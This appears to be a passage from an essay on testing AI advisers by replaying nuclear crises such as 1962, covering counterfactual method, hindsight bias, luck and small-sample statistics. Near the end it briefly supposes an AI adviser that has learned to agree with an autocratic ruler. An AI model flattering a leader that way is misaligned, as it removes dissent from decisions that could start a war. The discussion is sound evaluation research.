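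The most serious problem comes from the smallest-change test, under which a counterfactual should alter as little of history as possible. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, gives the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914 as a good case for a counterfactual, because the plot could so easily have failed. A democratic Soviet Union in 1945 is a bad case, because whatever had made the country democratic would have changed so much else that nobody could trace the results to democracy.

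Like a democratic Soviet Union, an AI adviser in 1962 would require many other changes to history. A government that could build one would have had decades more progress in electronics, and so better satellites, more accurate missiles and a different military doctrine. It might well have photographed the missile sites in September, or found the warheads. The economic historian Robert Fogel faced the same problem when he imagined nineteenth-century America without railways and supposed that people would have invented cars sooner. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that a country with the technology for cars could also have built railways.

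Changing the history might remove the crisis altogether. Lebow considers the claim that Richard Nixon would have bombed the missiles in Cuba if he had won the 1960 election. But Nixon might also have sent American forces to rescue the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, and then there would have been no Communist government in Cuba to host the missiles. Similarly, Khrushchev might never have tried to ship missiles there secretly if the United States had had modern satellites and software to search their images.

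If Kennedy had had an AI adviser, Moscow might have had one too. Lebow faults the historian Niall Ferguson for imagining a larger German army in 1914 without asking how France and Russia would have responded. In the missile crisis, Khrushchev might have used his AI adviser to predict that Kennedy's would recommend a blockade, and he could have planned for one.

A decent reply to these objections is that researchers can imagine an AI adviser in the Cabinet Room, leave the rest of 1962 unchanged, and assume that nobody finds its presence odd. *Squeezing Water out of Stones* (Virmajoki 2020) uses the example of what Virmajoki would have eaten if there had been no oatmeal in his kitchen. If the oatmeal was missing because he hadn't gone shopping, there would have been no bread either. But if the question is only about his taste in breakfasts, we can imagine the oatmeal gone and everything else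 in place.

Replaying a past crisis can test whether an AI's advice was sound, because that requires only the case file the AI was given and the memo it wrote. It doesn't show what a world with AI advisers would be like, since both sides would have them and the crises would be different. Governments deciding whether to buy such a system mostly need to know what that world would be like.

### From good advice to a different ending

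Advice changes history only if several other things also happen. Suppose the machine has a 70% chance of spotting the danger from the Navy's explosive signals, a 70% chance of getting the warning to Kennedy in time, a 50% chance of persuading him, and a 50% chance that his new order reaches the destroyers before they find B-59. The chance that the machine stops the signals is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 12%

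Lebow makes this point with a much longer chain, in which Mozart lives to sixty-five and so prevents both world wars. If each of five steps has a 50% chance, the whole chain has a probability of about 3%. He adds that a low probability for one path doesn't make the real outcome inevitable, because there are many other paths. The AI might have helped in some way that nobody has thought of.

Changing a past event can also leave the outcome the same. McGeorge Bundy said of the 1965 attack on an American base at Pleiku, which people often blame for the escalation in Vietnam, that "Pleikus are like streetcars" because another would soon come along. The political scientist Frank Harvey therefore wants every counterfactual to include a version in which the cause changes and the result doesn't. He argues that Al Gore, as president, would probably have gone to war in Iraq as George W. Bush did.

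If a machine had recommended the air strike in 1962, Kennedy could quite plausibly still have chosen the blockade, because the Joint Chiefs recommended the strike throughout the crisis and he turned them down. The danger that Brookings describes depends on the machine having the power to decide, or on a president trusting it more than Kennedy trusted his generals.

Scholars also disagree about which alternatives are fair to imagine. In Elman, Ferguson and Mueller (2017), *Forum on "Symposium on Counterfactual Analysis"*, Ferguson defends his rule that historians should consider only options that people at the time considered and recorded, asking whether the alternative is "to hold a séance". The rule would exclude options nobody had raised, and such an option might be an AI adviser's best contribution.

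Levy's version suits replays better. He allows an option that leaders missed because information accidentally failed to reach them, but not one they ignored because they thought its consequences would be unacceptable. Telling the destroyers to follow B-59 quietly would probably be allowed, since the White House may not have known they were hunting the submarine. Leaving the missiles in Cuba would not be, because Kennedy believed the consequences would be unacceptable.

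The tests about theory are harder to meet. Ferguson would drop the one about established theory because he thinks history has no established generalisations, and Levy concedes that international relations has very few. In the missile crisis, for example, Kennedy believed that Khrushchev had sent the missiles because he doubted the president's resolve. According to Lebow, later Soviet evidence suggested that Khrushchev had overestimated Kennedy's resolve, and had kept the shipment secret because he feared the American navy would stop his ships. An adviser built on Kennedy's theory would recommend a show of toughness in the next crisis. Former officials did draw that lesson, and Lebow thinks it contributed to the American intervention in Vietnam.

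For anyone designing a replay, the most useful test of a claim is projectability, meaning whether it supports predictions about new cases. The claim that AI would have saved us in 1962 fails this test because it yields no prediction that anyone can check. A more useful claim is that a program that lists unanswered questions gets officials to answer more of them, which could be tested in a staff exercise next month.

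### What people see once they know the ending

The people who grade a replay know how the crisis ended and can't choose to forget it. The standard evidence for this is a set of experiments from 1975, reprinted as Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. Fischhoff later wrote in *Hindsight bias* that a study of the missed warnings before Pearl Harbor had strongly influenced the experiments.

In one experiment, students in Israel read a short passage about a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then judged how likely each of four possible endings had been, based on the passage. One group did not know which ending was true. Each of the four other groups read an extra sentence that presented a different ending as the true one.

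| Ending | Average chance given by students told no ending | By students told that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Three of the four groups had read a false ending, and it still seemed more likely to them. Across four stories, learning an ending raised its apparent probability by an average of 10.8 percentage points and roughly doubled its apparent odds. Fischhoff called this effect "creeping determinism".

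The students' beliefs about who had won also affected which facts they thought mattered. The passage mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp defeats. Students who thought the British had won rated this fact's relevance 5.8 out of 7, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1. Someone marking a memo from October 1962 could similarly overrate Khrushchev's hints of compromise because they know he did compromise.

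Fischhoff then told other students the ending and asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. They still overestimated what they would have known. So people are not obviously better at ignoring what they know than the language models that researchers have told to forget it.

The size of this well-known effect is uncertain. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the 1975 work. One, with 890 people, found a moderate effect, and the other two, from 2024 and 2025, failed. The two failures are a reason to distrust the exact figure of 10.8 points, but they aren't enough to conclude that knowing the outcome is harmless.

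If the doubling is about right, it matters a good deal. Suppose a well-informed person on 20 October 1962 would have given the crisis a 70% chance of ending without fighting, or odds of 7 to 3. Doubling those odds gives 14 to 3, or 82%. The remembered risk of fighting is then 18% instead of 30%, so any adviser who warned of 30% seems alarmist in hindsight.

Some of that change could be legitimate. Fischhoff points out that a judge who has seen several almost identical wars should learn from how they ended. But the Cuban missile crisis happened only once, so we can learn much less from how it ended.

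#### Imagining the crisis going wrong

Tetlock and Lebow tried to reverse this effect with foreign policy experts. According to Lebow's early description, published the year before their full study, one group judged how inevitable the outcome of the missile crisis had been. A second group did the same after reading about three points at which the crisis could have gone differently, and a third also read arguments for why each alternative was plausible. The more of this material the experts had, the more open they thought the outcome had been. Lebow doesn't report the size of the change in that description.

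He also reports a survey of international relations specialists. Those who thought most highly of general theories were the most dismissive of alternative histories and the most likely to argue that events would soon have returned to their old course.

Lebow says that the method of making experts think about the danger of 1962 uses one bias to reduce another. Vivid stories seem more likely than they are. In an earlier experiment by other psychologists, people who read invented accounts of what might happen to patients after therapy then thought those events more likely, even when they knew the accounts were hypothetical. So if experts rate the danger higher after thinking about it, that alone does not show that they had underestimated it.

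In a made-up example, an expert gives a 20% chance that the crisis turns violent. Asked about each kind of violence separately, the expert gives 10% to fighting confined to Cuba, 8% to a clash over Berlin, 7% to a battle at sea and 5% to a nuclear exchange. If these outcomes don't overlap, their combined chance is 30%. The expert may have forgotten about Berlin the first time or overestimated each kind of violence the second time, and we can't tell which from the numbers.

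Researchers scoring a replay could ask some judges to estimate the overall risk and others to estimate each part of it separately. If one group finds an AI adviser's warning sensible and the other finds it hysterical, the researchers have learned about their judges but very little about the adviser.

### Luck and survival

All past nuclear crises ended without nuclear war, so replays of them make leaders look better than they may have been.

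Suppose leaders face 200 crises. They handle 100 of them well, with a 1% chance of nuclear war in each, and 100 badly, with a 10% chance in each. On average, 99 of the well-handled crises and 90 of the badly handled ones end without nuclear war. So leaders handled almost half of the survived crises (90 out of 189) badly. A historian who treats survival as proof of skill will draw lessons from those 90 as if leaders had handled them well.

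The people who were there disagreed about how much was luck. Hatfield's *Luck in war* quotes McNamara as saying that both sides "lucked out, absolutely lucked out", and contrasts him with Donald Rumsfeld, a later Secretary of Defense, who credited victory in the Cold War to resolve and courage. Nautilus reports that Dean Acheson, a former Secretary of State, attributed the peaceful end of the missile crisis to "plain dumb luck". Acheson had argued for an air strike, so he had a reason to prefer that explanation to admitting that Kennedy had been right.

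Pelopidas argues in *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017) that overconfidence in our ability to control nuclear weapons is itself dangerous. He examines three failures to learn from nuclear crises and finds that some sources of overconfidence are particularly acute in France. Johnson (2022), in *Counterfactual thinking & nuclear risk in the digital age*, describes how planners make this mistake by treating luck as negligible because they can't put a number on it.

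Surviving the four crises is evidence against the highest estimates of their risk, but it hardly helps distinguish a 1% risk from a 5% one. If each crisis had carried a 50% risk of nuclear war, the world would have had only a 6% chance of getting through all four. That chance is 41% if the risk per crisis was 20%, 81% if it was 5%, and 96% if it was 1%. Survival strictly rules out only a risk of 100%. Fischhoff asked who could refute someone claiming that the chance of thermonuclear war in the 1960s had been zero, or 7%, or 98.6%.

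A war bad enough to destroy civilisation would have left nobody to count it, which also weakens the evidence from survival. That evidence still has some value, because historians would have survived to record a smaller nuclear exchange, such as the use of a few tactical weapons on a Cuban beach.

Testing AI only on crises that ended without nuclear war is especially unfair to advice that differs from what the leaders did. Suppose the blockade carried a 5% risk of nuclear war, and an AI proposed a better plan with a 2% risk. Because we know the blockade ended peacefully, its risk looks like zero, while the untried plan still appears to carry a 2% risk. A fair comparison would estimate both risks as they stood when the decision was made.

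The unfairness can also favour the AI. Nobody can show that an untried plan would have failed, which is why Berkoff's assistant did so well. But an adviser good enough to prevent a crisis would get no credit, because there would be no crisis to replay.

Johnson responds by imagining future crises as well as past ones. In one of his scenarios, China and the United States are already fighting in the South China Sea when a third party disables early-warning satellites on both sides. Each blames the other, China delegates launch authority to remote AI systems, and the crisis ends with Chinese nuclear strikes on American bases in Guam. Nobody knows how such a crisis would end, so hindsight can't bias the scenario, but there are also no archival records to check it against.

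Johnson judges such scenarios more by whether they change what policymakers notice and do than by whether they predict anything. That standard seems right for a training exercise but is risky for evidence, because a gripping scenario can change minds in the wrong direction. He partly guards against this by asking for realistic scenarios that evidence could count against. He also suggests asking afterwards what a scenario overestimated, what it left out and whom it surprised.

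### Three right answers out of three

Suppose an AI adviser gives good advice in three replays out of three. If its true failure rate is *f*, and the cases are independent, the chance of no failures is (1 − *f*)³. Even with a failure rate of 63%, that is

0.37³ ≈ 5%

At the usual 95% confidence level, three successful replays can't rule out a failure rate of almost two in three. An adviser that fails in half of all crises would pass all three replays one time in eight.

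| Independent cases, all without a failure | Highest failure rate still compatible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% takes 299 cases without a failure, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. If there is one failure, it takes 473 cases. The four crises used here happened within about 21 years, and at that pace 299 crises would take almost 1,600 years.

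These are upper limits, and the true rate could be much lower. After three successes, Laplace's rule of succession gives a single estimate of the failure rate, 1 in 5. The rule assumes that every failure rate was equally likely to begin with, which is too optimistic for some advisers and too pessimistic for others.

Human advisers fail too, so a president might reasonably ask only that the AI do better than they do. Showing that also takes many cases. If human advisers give bad advice in 20% of crises and the AI in 10%, researchers would need to test each on roughly 200 crises to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

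The calculation also assumes that every case is a clear pass or fail. Martin Hellman, who wants to apply the risk analysis used for nuclear reactors to nuclear deterrence, points out that a reactor's cooling pump usually either works or doesn't, whereas crises vary continuously. Advice does too, since a memo of 27 October 1962 might explain the danger of an invasion very well but not mention submarines. Grading each part separately gives researchers more information about each case, but the number of crises stays the same.

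#### Neither independent nor random

The evidence is weaker than it appears in the table because the cases are linked. All four involve the same two superpowers, and the two crises of 1983 were about six weeks apart, under the same Soviet leadership. The same model would advise in every replay, and the same researchers would probably grade it. If an adviser that does well on 1962 is bound to do well on the others, then three successes provide no more evidence than one, and the limit goes back up to 95%.

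Running the model more often doesn't make up for having so few crises. A thousand runs on the file for 20 October 1962 show precisely how often it recommends a blockade on that file, but they still cover only one crisis. Researchers could invent 299 more cases in an afternoon, but those would show how the model does on the kind of crises researchers invent.

These crises are also not a random sample, since researchers chose them largely because they are well documented. Future crises may involve quite different people. McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, observes that many leaders of newer nuclear powers run personal regimes, with fewer institutions to restrain them. Their biases therefore have more influence on what they do. One such bias is the illusion of validity, or too much confidence in a judgement because the evidence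 seems to form a neat story.

Kennedy had ExComm to argue with, and Brezhnev had a Politburo that mostly opposed sending troops. An AI adviser that helped a president who already heard several opinions might do harm when advising a ruler who hears only one, particularly if it has learned to agree with him, but none of the four crises can test that.

### What one case can still show

People who run replays can answer that they meant to find specific problems, not to measure reliability. A single replay can reveal a flaw in the adviser, a report the adviser should have had, or a question nobody asked.

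After CIA officer Aldrich Ames was arrested for spying for Moscow, Lebow writes, the agency asked a team of experts how it might have caught him earlier. They imagined various security procedures and asked which would have exposed him. They could be fairly precise because they knew a lot about Ames's habits and his Soviet handlers' methods. The team studied only one spy, but it could find the gaps he had used without knowing how many other spies there were. Lebow agrees with the political scientist Steven Weber that counterfactuals are more useful as "learning devices" than as data points.

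This defence works well when the flaw is visible in the advice itself. If a model reads "90% of the missiles" as "a 90% chance of destroying them all", or counts one Israeli opinion four times, a reader can identify the mistake without estimating what Khrushchev or Sadat would have done. The defence is much weaker when the supposed flaw is that the advice would have led to war, because that claim depends on the whole chain of guesses.

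The flaw must also be one that someone could have found without knowing how the crisis ended, and the best evidence for that is a document from the time. By that standard, it is fair to fault an adviser for never asking about nuclear weapons on Soviet submarines, but not for failing to single out the bunker at Bejucal without a reason to look there.

Researchers can check whether a flaw recurs by changing the names, weapons and numbers in the scenario. If the model makes the same mistake again, they have learned something about the model, but if the mistake disappears, the wording of one document may have caused it. They should also test any proposed remedy on cases from quiet days to check for false alarms.

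Replays are better at finding common flaws than rare ones. A flaw that shows up in half of all crises has an 88% chance of appearing at least once in three independent replays. For a flaw that shows up in one crisis in five, the chance is 49%, and for one in a hundred it is 3%. Finding no flaws in replays of 1962, 1973 and 1983 is therefore weak evidence that the AI's advice has none, and the rare flaws could be the ones that start a war.
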